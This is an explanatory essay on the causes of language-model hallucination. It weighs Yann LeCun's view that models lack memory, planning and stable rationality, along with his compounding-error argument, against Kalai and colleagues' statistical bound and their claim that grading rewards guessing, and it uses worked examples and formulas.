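# Why large language models hallucinate: memory, planning and stable rationality as proposed causes

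## What hallucination means and how a language model answers a question

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They answer many questions correctly but sometimes state falsehoods in the same confident tone, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. Researchers have not agreed on the cause. One explanation is that models lack abilities a mind needs, chiefly lasting memory, planning and stable rationality. Competing explanations include the statistics of training, tests that reward guessing, and models' poor ability to estimate whether their answers are correct.

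*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 11 May 2025, the model was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three separate attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Even someone who did not know that could tell that at least two were wrong, because the answers differed.

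It may be unsurprising that the model failed to give the right date, since few documents are likely to mention a computer scientist's birthday and no reader, however intelligent, could work it out from other facts. It is harder to see why the model gave a date at all when the prompt invited it to hold back, and the reasons it lacked the right date may not explain why it made one up.

### From question to answer

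A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one token, appends it, and feeds the lengthened text back to the model for the next step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product with one factor per token:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

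The bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the final token given everything before it.

A language model usually chooses the next token by sampling, which means drawing at random according to each token's probability. A token with probability 0.3 is drawn about three times in ten. A number called the random seed determines the result of a particular draw, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. Low temperatures keep the output close to the most probable tokens. High temperatures give more variety but also more risk of error, as the clinical neuroscientists de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues note in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026).

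Sampling can explain why the three birthdays differ. Suppose a model spread its probability evenly over fifty dates, 2% each. Two attempts would match only one time in fifty, yet each answer would be a bare date with no indication of its low probability. Sampling does not explain why the answers are false, however. At the lowest temperature, the model would repeat its most probable date, which could still be wrong. Writing one token at a time is not a sufficient explanation either, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, human speakers also produce one word at a time.

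The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them. Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the material as plain web pages and e-books. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing a document but is not yet an assistant. If the document so far reads "Adam Kalai was born on", a base model will tend to continue with a date, because such sentences usually do.

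Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For DeepSeek-V3, it consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This stage took about 5,000 hours of graphics processor time, compared with 2.66 million for pretraining. It still matters, because a model can learn during post-training to write "I don't know" where a base model would write a date.

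Many newer models write intermediate text, which developers call thinking or reasoning, before the final answer. The model produces this text token by token, like any other, and the final answer depends on it as it does on all earlier text. DeepSeek built its thinking model, R1, on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. Models that think can still hallucinate. When Kalai and colleagues asked R1 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave a false title and the year 2005; the dissertation dates from 2001. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes three chatbots that all answered wrongly in November 2025 when asked what "PGGB" stands for. DeepSeek, with its thinking mode on, answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment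 fund.

### Four places where a fact can sit

The complaint that a model "lacks memory" can mean several things, because information can reach an answer from four places.

A model's weights store what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric memory. This memory has no separate entry for each person and is limited to what the training text covered. It stays fixed while people use the model, so a user who corrects a wrong birthday does not change it. The context window is the text a model can read while it produces an answer: the question, the conversation so far, any document the user has pasted in, and the model's own thinking. DeepSeek-V3's window holds up to about 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book.

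An external store, such as a search engine or a company's database, is outside the model. Software looks up passages there and copies them into the context window. Persistent memory is information that a system keeps and updates across conversations or tasks. De Boer and colleagues describe persistent memory since GPT-4 as limited, under the user's control, and far from a continuously updated record of the system's own past.

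Each of these could have helped with Kalai's birthday. Training text that repeated the date often could have put it in the weights, a pasted biography would have put it in the context window, and a web search might have found it. Persistent memory would have helped only if someone had told the system the date in an earlier conversation. If the system had stored only the first answer, 3 July, the model might have given that date all three times, and its answers would have been consistent but still wrong.

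### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which leaves open whether the model expressed any doubt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. About 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a supplied text, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did.

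Kim and colleagues argue for defining a hallucination narrowly, as a false statement that a model makes confidently, without signalling doubt. This definition is more useful than a broader one for asking about causes. "Confidently" describes the wording, not the probability behind it, so a flat "15 June" counts as confident even if the model gave that date a probability of 2%. Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A reply such as "possibly 15 June, but I am not sure" is neither a hallucination nor an abstention, because it gives a false date but warns the reader to check it.

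A model that declines to give Kalai's birthday may know as little about the date as a model that invents one. A study that scores both replies as failures measures missing knowledge and cannot explain why only one of the models made something up.

Errors against a supplied text are a different problem, so evidence about them does not automatically apply to the birthday case. Many papers call an error "intrinsic" if it contradicts the prompt or a source document, and "extrinsic" if it conflicts with the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues give a simple intrinsic example. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and other chatbots counted as many as seven. A missing fact cannot explain these errors, because the word is in the question. A more likely cause is the token format, which presents the word to the model in chunks rather than letters.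 A summary can also be unfaithful without being false, if it adds something true that its source does not contain.

### Why some researchers prefer "confabulation"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus, such as a voice that a patient hears when nobody is speaking. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model perceives nothing and propose the term "confabulation" instead. In medicine, confabulation means giving a false account that fills a gap in memory, without intent to deceive. Doctors see it in dementia and other conditions that severely impair memory.

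Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a patient with damage to the frontal part of the brain. Henry says he has been married for four months, but he has been married for thirty years. When asked how he can already have four children, he says they were adopted, which is also false. He believes both answers. Bortolotti also quotes a definition by Coltheart and Turner that closely fits the birthday case. By their definition, a person confabulates when they don't know the answer to a question but answer it anyway instead of saying "I don't know", with no intention to deceive.

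I am wary of inferring from this likeness that models hallucinate because they lack memory, and so are the clinicians. The idea has some appeal because Henry has the same symptom and his memory is damaged.

De Boer and colleagues hold that patients and models behave similarly but that the underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally. Henry presumably once remembered his wedding, whereas a model may never have learned Kalai's date. Even in patients, confabulation involves more than a gap in memory. De Boer and colleagues describe a kind of mental editor that checks whether a retrieved memory fits with what else the person remembers and has said, and confabulations get through when that check fails.

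AI researchers have given "hallucination" conflicting technical meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training text contained a misconception. Kim and colleagues use the word only for confident wrong answers that persist across every rewording and setting they try.

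The sotorasib answer is not a confabulation under that second definition, because the model sometimes gets it right. A misconception that a model repeats under every wording is a confabulation for Kim and colleagues but not for Farquhar and colleagues. Kalai's birthday could satisfy both definitions, provided that no rewording brought out the right date or an admission of doubt. The two papers share an author, Yarin Gal of Oxford. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of how well models detect scientific errors, uses "confabulation" in a third sense, to mean fluent, plausible text with subtle factual mistakes. A result about "confabulations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the paper uses.

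### What it takes to show a cause

To show that something causes hallucination, an experimenter has to change the suspected cause, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the number of false statements changes. Kalai and colleagues did this kind of experiment with one small factor, the scoring rule stated alongside each question. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 4,326 factual questions under rules that gave an abstention between nothing and 90% of the credit for a correct answer. The models abstained more as that credit rose. Their weights and the questions stayed the same, so the stated rule made the difference. This does not establish that grading during development made the models guess in the first place. Testing that would require training copies of one model that differed only in how developers graded them.

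Comparisons between released models are weaker evidence. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, so pretraining cannot explain a difference between them, but their post-training differed in other ways besides the use of thinking.

The experimenter also has to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate but would be useless. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 15. Its guess rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is 45 out of 60, or 75%. If a change to the model turns 30 of the wrong answers into abstentions and leaves the 40 correct answers alone, the guess rate falls to 25% without any new knowledge being added to the model.

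Some interventions can show that a cause was necessary for an error but not that it was sufficient. Adding Kalai's birthday to the prompt would almost certainly correct the error, which would show that the error depended on the missing date. It would not show that the missing date was enough to cause the error, because a model without the date can still answer "I don't know."

According to the missing-abilities view, DeepSeek-V3 invented dates because it had no lasting memory to consult, no plan beyond the next few words, and no stable set of beliefs that a made-up date could contradict. The view that blames training and grading is that the date was too rare in the training text to learn, and that a guess has some chance of earning credit on the usual tests while "I don't know" has none. According to the view that models misjudge what they know, DeepSeek-V3 invented dates because its internal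 signal of whether there was anything to recall was faulty or unused.

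## The view that language models lack abilities a mind needs

The best-known advocate of the missing-abilities view is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who won the 2018 Turing Award. In May 2024, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the *Financial Times* that language models have little grasp of logic, do not understand the physical world, lack persistent memory, cannot plan hierarchically and "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". He also said that they answer accurately only if they have had the right training data. Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* (2024) quotes the interview.

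LeCun uses this list mainly to argue that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. When an interviewer asked him why the models make things up, he gave a different explanation.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun explained the items more fully in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He uses "understanding the physical world" to mean knowing what babies learn by watching, such as that objects have weight and that only some things move by themselves. He thinks text contains little of this knowledge because people do not tell each other what everyone already knows. In the slides for a Harvard lecture that month, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data by sight as a language model's training text contains. He has since raised his figure for the text and lowered his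 figure for the child. By July 2026, he estimated that the two were about equal, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

Hierarchical planning means breaking a distant goal into nearer ones. LeCun gives the example of a trip from his New York office to Paris. He must first get to the airport, which requires a taxi, and to get a taxi he has to go down to the street. He thinks people also plan what they say. A bilingual person can work out a mathematical point before deciding whether to explain it in French or English, whereas a language model, in his account, produces one word after another without planning the answer.

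LeCun also objects that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, so a hard question gets no more than an easy one if the answers are equally long. He said this before thinking models became common. Those models can use more tokens on a harder question, which partly answers his objection. He had already called one way of using extra computation, generating many candidate answers and keeping the best, "incredibly wasteful".

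LeCun's list has changed little, but its emphasis has shifted. In a Paris talk in February 2025, he presented it as a specification for future systems (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). That November he announced his departure from Meta, and he started a company, AMI Labs, to build such systems. Smith (2025), writing in *Fortune*, listed an understanding of physics and persistent memory among its aims. In 2026 LeCun talked more about predicting consequences, and the reports of his remarks at Brown University and in Seoul don't mention memory. At Brown in April, he said that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In Seoul in October, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a fully self-driving car.

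LeCun has also softened his position on mathematics. The 2024 slides listed it among the things language models are not good for, but in Seoul he said that they excel at coding and mathematics, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes his explanation that reasoning in these two fields is more or less the manipulation of symbols. The physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind went further in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered, arguing that models solve olympiad problems absent from their training data and develop internal pathways for calculation that nobody programmed. If Brown is right, "cannot reason" was too strong a claim even about the kind of system LeCun had in mind.

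### World models as the alternative

LeCun wants to replace language models with systems built around a world model, which he defines as a predictor of the state that would follow from the current state of the world and an imagined action. A planning system would estimate the present situation, imagine a sequence of actions, use the world model to predict where they lead, and measure how far the result falls from the goal. It would then adjust the actions and repeat the process until the predicted result is good enough.

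The world model would learn mostly from video. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details. Predicting every pixel of the next frame does not work, because no system could foresee details such as the texture of a carpet that comes into view as a camera pans round a room. AMI Labs' versions of JEPA can already flag physically impossible events in a video, according to French Tech Journal.

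For conversation, he proposes a system that plans what to say before choosing the words. It would first search for an answer in abstract form, using a scoring network that gives low scores to answers that suit the question and high scores to those that don't. The system would revise its draft answer to lower the score, then put the result into words.

It is unclear how much this would help with Adam Kalai's birthday, for which DeepSeek-V3 made up three dates, including 3 July. Training on video would not teach a system the right date. The scoring network could reject 3 July only if it had learned the right date elsewhere, or if it scored every date poorly and the system then declined to answer. In the second case, the system would avoid the hallucination by detecting that it lacked the date. The scoring network might do that well, but not because it understood physics or could plan trips.

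### What LeCun says about hallucination

When Fridman asked why language models hallucinate, LeCun began with the risk that each token a model writes will take it outside the set of reasonable answers, rather than with memory or the physical world. He added that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are so numerous and varied that no training can cover them all, and the model may answer them with nonsense.

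The point about coverage is close to the rival view that hallucination comes from the statistics of training, since training tends to miss questions like a little-known researcher's birthday. LeCun went on to say that one would rather have a system that can reason and plan than a giant lookup table, which loosely connects hallucination to the missing abilities. One of his Harvard slides suggests a similar connection by placing factual errors and inconsistency just above the statement that language models have no common sense or memory and cannot plan their answers, but it gives no argument linking them.

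LeCun's recent talks offer even less support for an explanation of hallucination. The reports from Brown and Seoul do not mention hallucination. He calls language models a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence, and he could be right about that without having explained why they hallucinate.

A lack of common sense, reasoning and planning cannot be enough to make a system invent things. A library catalogue has none of these abilities, yet it returns no results when it holds no match. The missing-abilities view therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that a system which produces fluent text must have these abilities to stay truthful.

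### Hallucination in two other lists of limits

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar list, based on experiments with an early version of GPT-4 at Microsoft. It includes missing long-term memory, difficulty with planning ahead, inconsistency, and human-like irrationality such as confirmation bias. The idea that models lack "stable rationality" is closer to this list than to LeCun's. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because the model it describes predates thinking models and routine web search, but its classification is still informative. It puts made-up facts under poor confidence calibration, meaning that the model had trouble telling when it was guessing, and lists memory and planning separately.

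In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tie hallucination to memory more directly. They divide general intelligence into ten broad abilities, following a psychological theory of human cognition. They treat storing long-term memories and retrieving them as separate abilities, and they classify hallucination as a failure of retrieval.

This claim is narrower than "models hallucinate because they have no lasting memory". A system that began to remember its conversations would improve at storage but might still retrieve facts from its weights just as unreliably. The classification also fits some errors better than others. When DeepSeek-V3 got Kalai's birthday wrong, retrieval failed only if the model had learned the date. Otherwise it had nothing to retrieve, and its mistake was answering at all. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a scheme for scoring models, so they put hallucination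 under memory as a choice of category, not as an experimental finding about its cause.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's token-by-token explanation is the most precise part of his case. Picture every possible text as a path through a branching tree, with a branch for each token that could come next. Some paths are correct answers. If each token has a probability e of leaving the correct paths, a text of n tokens is correct with probability

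P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this gives 37% at 100 tokens and under 1% at 500. LeCun concludes in his slides that models which write this way "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. In earlier posts, collected on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can reduce e but denied that it can eliminate the decline. Halving a small e roughly doubles the length at which a model reaches the same chance of failure.

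The worry that a language model's errors compound is older than chatbots. A model learns from text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) sets mathematical bounds on the total error. At best errors do not accumulate, and at worst the total grows with the square of the text's length. These bounds are too far apart for theory alone to settle whether errors compound.

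Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and an error is permanent. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption", and MCnad, in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, notes that LeCun stated the same condition when he repeated the argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

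Independence matters less than this suggests. Let e₁ be the probability that the first token leaves the correct paths, e₂ the probability that the second does so if the first did not, and so on. Then

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

holds exactly, however the errors depend on each other. The exponential decline appears only if these probabilities stay up as the text gets longer. Suppose that 3 tokens in a 100-token answer are risky, with a 10% chance of error each, and that the others are safe. The answer is correct 73% of the time. Add 400 more safe tokens and it is still correct 73% of the time. Applying the average error rate of 0.3% to all 500 tokens would give 22%.

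Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real text is like this. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context, and propose that reliability depends on the number of these key tokens, k:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key is the error rate on key tokens, and e_non is the much lower error rate on the other tokens. If k levels off as a text grows, the risk levels off too.

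The argument is weakest on whether k levels off. If the share of key tokens stays at 9%, k grows in proportion to length and the decline is still exponential, only slower. A 500-token text would contain 45 key tokens. All 45 would be right 64% of the time at a 1% error rate on each, but less than 1% of the time at a 10% error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one test. An essay that develops a single thesis might need few further decisions after its opening, but a biography that gives a new date in every sentence probably keeps adding key tokens. Invented facts are a problem in biographies.

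LeCun's concession about coding is also hard to reconcile with a high e, because one wrong token can break a program. To write a 2,000-token program correctly nine times in ten, without correcting any mistakes, a model would need an error rate of about one in 19,000 tokens. Such a low rate is possible, and because nobody measures e independently, a defender of the formula can always choose a smaller value. Measuring how success changes with output length would be a better test of the formula.

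### What happens when a model can recover

The argument depends most on the assumption that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal treatment of the problem, explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) gives a reason for the assumption, which is that a model cannot roll back an early mistake by itself, so the mistake may spread through the reasoning that follows. A model writing one token after another cannot delete what it has written, but it can write "that is wrong" and start again.

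A small change to the arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that at each step a right line of text goes wrong with probability e, and a wrong line returns to a right one with probability r. If pₜ is the probability that the text is right after t steps, then

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₜ + r(1 − pₜ)

The first term is the probability that the text was right and stayed right, and the second is the probability that it was wrong and recovered. As the text gets longer, p approaches r/(e + r), which is 90% when e = 0.01 and r = 0.09. If r is zero, the equation reduces to LeCun's formula.

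| Tokens written | Right, with no recovery | Right, with r = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | under 1% | 90% |

The value of r is only an illustration. Miranda proposes comparing success rates at different lengths in systems that check each step, to test whether a recovery model of this kind fits better than LeCun's formula, but gives no results.

The main evidence that models recover from errors is that they can reach a wrong answer in their intermediate text and correct it before giving a final answer. The chance of error can therefore go down as well as up as a model generates text. One commenter on the GreaterWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* considers this evidence decisive.

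Another commenter defends a different version of the argument, in which each token a model writes moves the text slightly further from anything in its training data. In a chess commentary, a model might write that a queen has been captured when it has not, a mistake not found in chess books, and then continue as if the capture were real. The commenter grants that self-correction refutes the claim that factual errors can only accumulate, but argues that the text still drifts away from human writing. The post's author replies that text can be very unlike what people write and still be true.

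The defender also weakened LeCun's conclusion by conceding that the trouble comes from learning purely by imitation, and that a model trained on enough examples of its own mistakes and their corrections could stay coherent. The defender doubted that anyone could collect enough of them. Reinforcement learning provides something similar, because the model practises on text it has written itself and scores well when it reaches a good answer. LeCun anticipated this reply in his posts, writing that reinforcement learning from human feedback may reduce e but leaves the exponential divergence in place. That holds only if such training does not also teach the model to recover from its mistakes. When Fridman suggested that the truth might pull the model's answers towards it, LeCun again disagreed, because the prompts the model has never seen vastly outnumber those it has.

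A model that can recover from errors can still mislead readers. The middle column of the table gives the probability that the text has never gone wrong, while the right-hand column gives the probability that it is right at that point, regardless of earlier errors. The right-hand column is the relevant one for a model that thinks before answering, since the user sees only the final answer. But in a biography written straight out, a false date in the second sentence misleads the reader even if the third sentence is accurate. If each line has a 90% chance of being right, a tenth of the lines would still be wrong.

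The compounding argument also fails to explain short hallucinations. An answer such as "15 June" is only a few tokens long. With e = 0.01, a four-token answer would be right 96% of the time, yet DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on all three attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues' model explains this case better, because the error rate on a key token can be very high when the language model lacks the fact. Their claim that such gaps make every attempt fail in the same way is too strong, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates.

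### Three predictions

If language models make things up because they lack memory, planning or stable rationality, confident false statements should become less common when developers add these abilities. LeCun might not accept this as a test of his own position, because he wants a new kind of system rather than additions to the present one.

If a lack of memory causes hallucination, a model with a store that lasts across conversations should make fewer false statements than the same model without one. Questions the store cannot answer test this more clearly, because supplying a missing fact should help whatever the cause of hallucination. A system with a lasting record of what it has learned might find that the record contains nothing about Kalai, and abstain.

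If weak planning causes hallucination, a model that plans its answer before writing should hallucinate less than one that starts writing immediately. If errors also compound, false statements should become more frequent further into a text, even when the later facts are no more obscure than the earlier ones. Experiments can test whether early errors cause later ones by planting an error near the start and counting the errors that follow.

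If a lack of stable rationality causes hallucination, then making a model's answers consistent with each other and with the evidence it is given should reduce the number of false answers. DeepSeek-V3's three dates contradicted each other, so a model that detected the conflict might have withdrawn them all. Consistent answers can still be false, so a fall in contradictions alone would not confirm the prediction.

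## The view that training and grading produce guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues offer a rival explanation that doesn't depend on models lacking an ability. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech posted the paper in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

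The claim about pretraining is a theorem, but the claim about grading needs different evidence because it combines a short calculation with a conjecture about how developers work.

### From recognising true statements to writing them

The theorem links two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. In the recognition task, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, a model must sort true statements from false ones. Half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can do this because it assigns a probability to any text. Statements with a probability above some threshold count as valid, and the rest count as errors. Roughly, the model's rate of writing falsehoods is at least twice its rate of sorting mistakes.

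To make this exact, let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| texts in each. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the training distribution, which gives errors no probability at all, and let p̂(x) be the probability that the model gives it. The threshold is 1/|E|, which is the probability each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors and spread its probability evenly over them. Then

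err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side, err, is the probability that a text the model writes is an error, and err_iiv is the share of the pile that the sorter gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, is the difference between how often the model's output falls in T, the set of texts above the threshold, and how often the training text does.

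The proof counts the model's falsehoods above and below the threshold separately. Each falsehood above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the sorter's error rate, because falsehoods make up half the pile and each is equally likely. The model writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The sorter also errs when it rejects a truth, which adds b/2 to its error rate, where b is the share of the training text that falls at or below the threshold. The model's own output falls there with probability at least b − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that output can be true, because there are only |V| true texts and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, is false. Adding the falsehoods above and below the threshold gives the bound.

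The bound is nearly exact for birthdays that never appear in the training text. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. A model with no information spreads its probability evenly over all the dates, which puts every date just below the threshold. The sorter therefore rejects the whole pile, and half of those rejections are wrong. With err_iiv = 1/2 and δ = 0, the bound is 363/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

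### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a weak measure of calibration. They compare it to checking whether a forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matches how often it rains, without checking each forecast separately.

Pretraining tends to shrink δ. The penalty in pretraining is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, so the model does better by giving real text more probability. Suppose we multiply all the model's probabilities in T by a factor s and rescale the total to one. At s = 1, the slope of the penalty with respect to s is p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the penalty, and a well-trained model should have few such easy improvements left. Consistent with this, the GPT-4 base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after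 post-training.

### Facts with no pattern

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so a good model distinguishes correct spellings from misspellings and rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer a person's birthday if the training text omits it. The error rate on such arbitrary facts therefore depends on how many of them the training text leaves out.

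In 2024, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* estimated the chance that the next statement about a birthday concerns someone not yet mentioned in the training text. It used the Good–Turing estimate, which originated with Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one birthday statement from the training text at random, the person it concerns will be missing from the rest exactly when no other statement is about them. The chance that the next statement concerns someone new is therefore about equal to the share of existing statements that concern someone mentioned only once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, or sr.

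When the training text never mentions a person, the model's probabilities cannot depend on that person's true birthday. One can imagine drawing the date at random after training has finished. Whatever the sorter does, it will be wrong half the time on average about such people, and the theorem doubles that half. The result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

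where m is the number of wrong answers available for each question, 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in a finite training set. If 20% of birthday statements concern people mentioned exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" depends on N. With a hundred million statements, the corrections other than δ lower the 20% to 18%. With one million, they lower it to under 8%.

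The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If 80 of 100 statements concern ten celebrities and the other 20 concern one person each, the singleton rate is 20%, although two-thirds of the people appear only once. The model may have memorised all the birthdays that are mentioned only once. They matter because they indicate how many other people are missing from the training text.

Kalai and colleagues also show that a simple learner comes close to this minimum. It memorises every birthday it has seen and, for everyone else, spreads its guesses evenly over the possible dates. It outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training text, so adding admissions of ignorance to the text would not stop a base model from hallucinating. The model would learn to abstain at the rate people do in the text and would still guess the rest of the time. Miao and Kearns have tested the relationship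 between hallucination, facts seen only once in training and calibration, and Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely corroborate it.

### Invented references and poor models

The bound based on once-seen facts does not explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. A published article is usually mentioned in many places, including its author's web page and other articles' reference lists, so few articles should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about these articles, and that a different architecture or learning algorithm might reduce such errors.

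*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined this with 9,108 academic papers. Models invented authors less often for papers with more citations, as one would expect if repetition helps, but the improvement was slow. Even for papers with 129 to 256 citations, the models reproduced the complete list of authors, with no additions or omissions, less than 5% of the time, though they picked the right authors from multiple-choice options more than 95% of the time. A complete list is a demanding standard, but the gap suggests that the training text had supplied much of the information.

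Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like these to "poor models", which cannot represent a distinction or have not learned it well. Their simplest example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". But it predicts the next word from "out of" in both sentences, so across the two it must be wrong at least half the time. A modern example is DeepSeek-V3, which miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter in its thinking and counts them reliably.

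They also list other causes. An answer may be too hard to compute, as when a question asks the model to decrypt a message without the key. A prompt may be unlike the training text. The training text may also contain falsehoods, some of which post-training corrects.

The category of poor models partly supports LeCun's view, so the two sides agree more about these errors than their slogans suggest. A trigram model fails because its context is too short, and R1 succeeded at counting because of an added ability. If invented references have a similar cause, a better architecture might prevent them.

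### The conflict over architecture

They do disagree about arbitrary facts. The proof uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to whole texts, so it does not depend on the model producing text one token at a time or being a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models that reason and search. The bound would also apply to a system with persistent memory and a planner if developers trained it to match the distribution of text that omits Kalai's birthday.

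The *Nature* version refers throughout to next-word prediction, meaning that the probability of a text is written as a product with one factor per word. Any distribution over texts can be written this way, so the phrase makes the claim look narrower than it is. The paper concludes that hallucination results from training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

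The system LeCun proposes might still avoid the bound. It would search for an answer instead of drawing one from a distribution fitted to text, so it might not be calibrated in the sense the bound requires. But it would have to abstain when it did not have the date.

### How a model can escape the bound

A language model can say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they describe a system that could never hallucinate. It answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

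The formula allows this because such a system has a large δ. Suppose the training text always gives a date, but a model gives the correct date for only half of the birthdays in question and answers "I don't know" for the rest. The sorter rejects the true dates that the model does not give, which make up a quarter of the pile, so 2·err_iiv is 1/2. But δ is also 1/2, because half of the model's output is "I don't know", a reply that never occurs in the training text. The bound is therefore zero or below.

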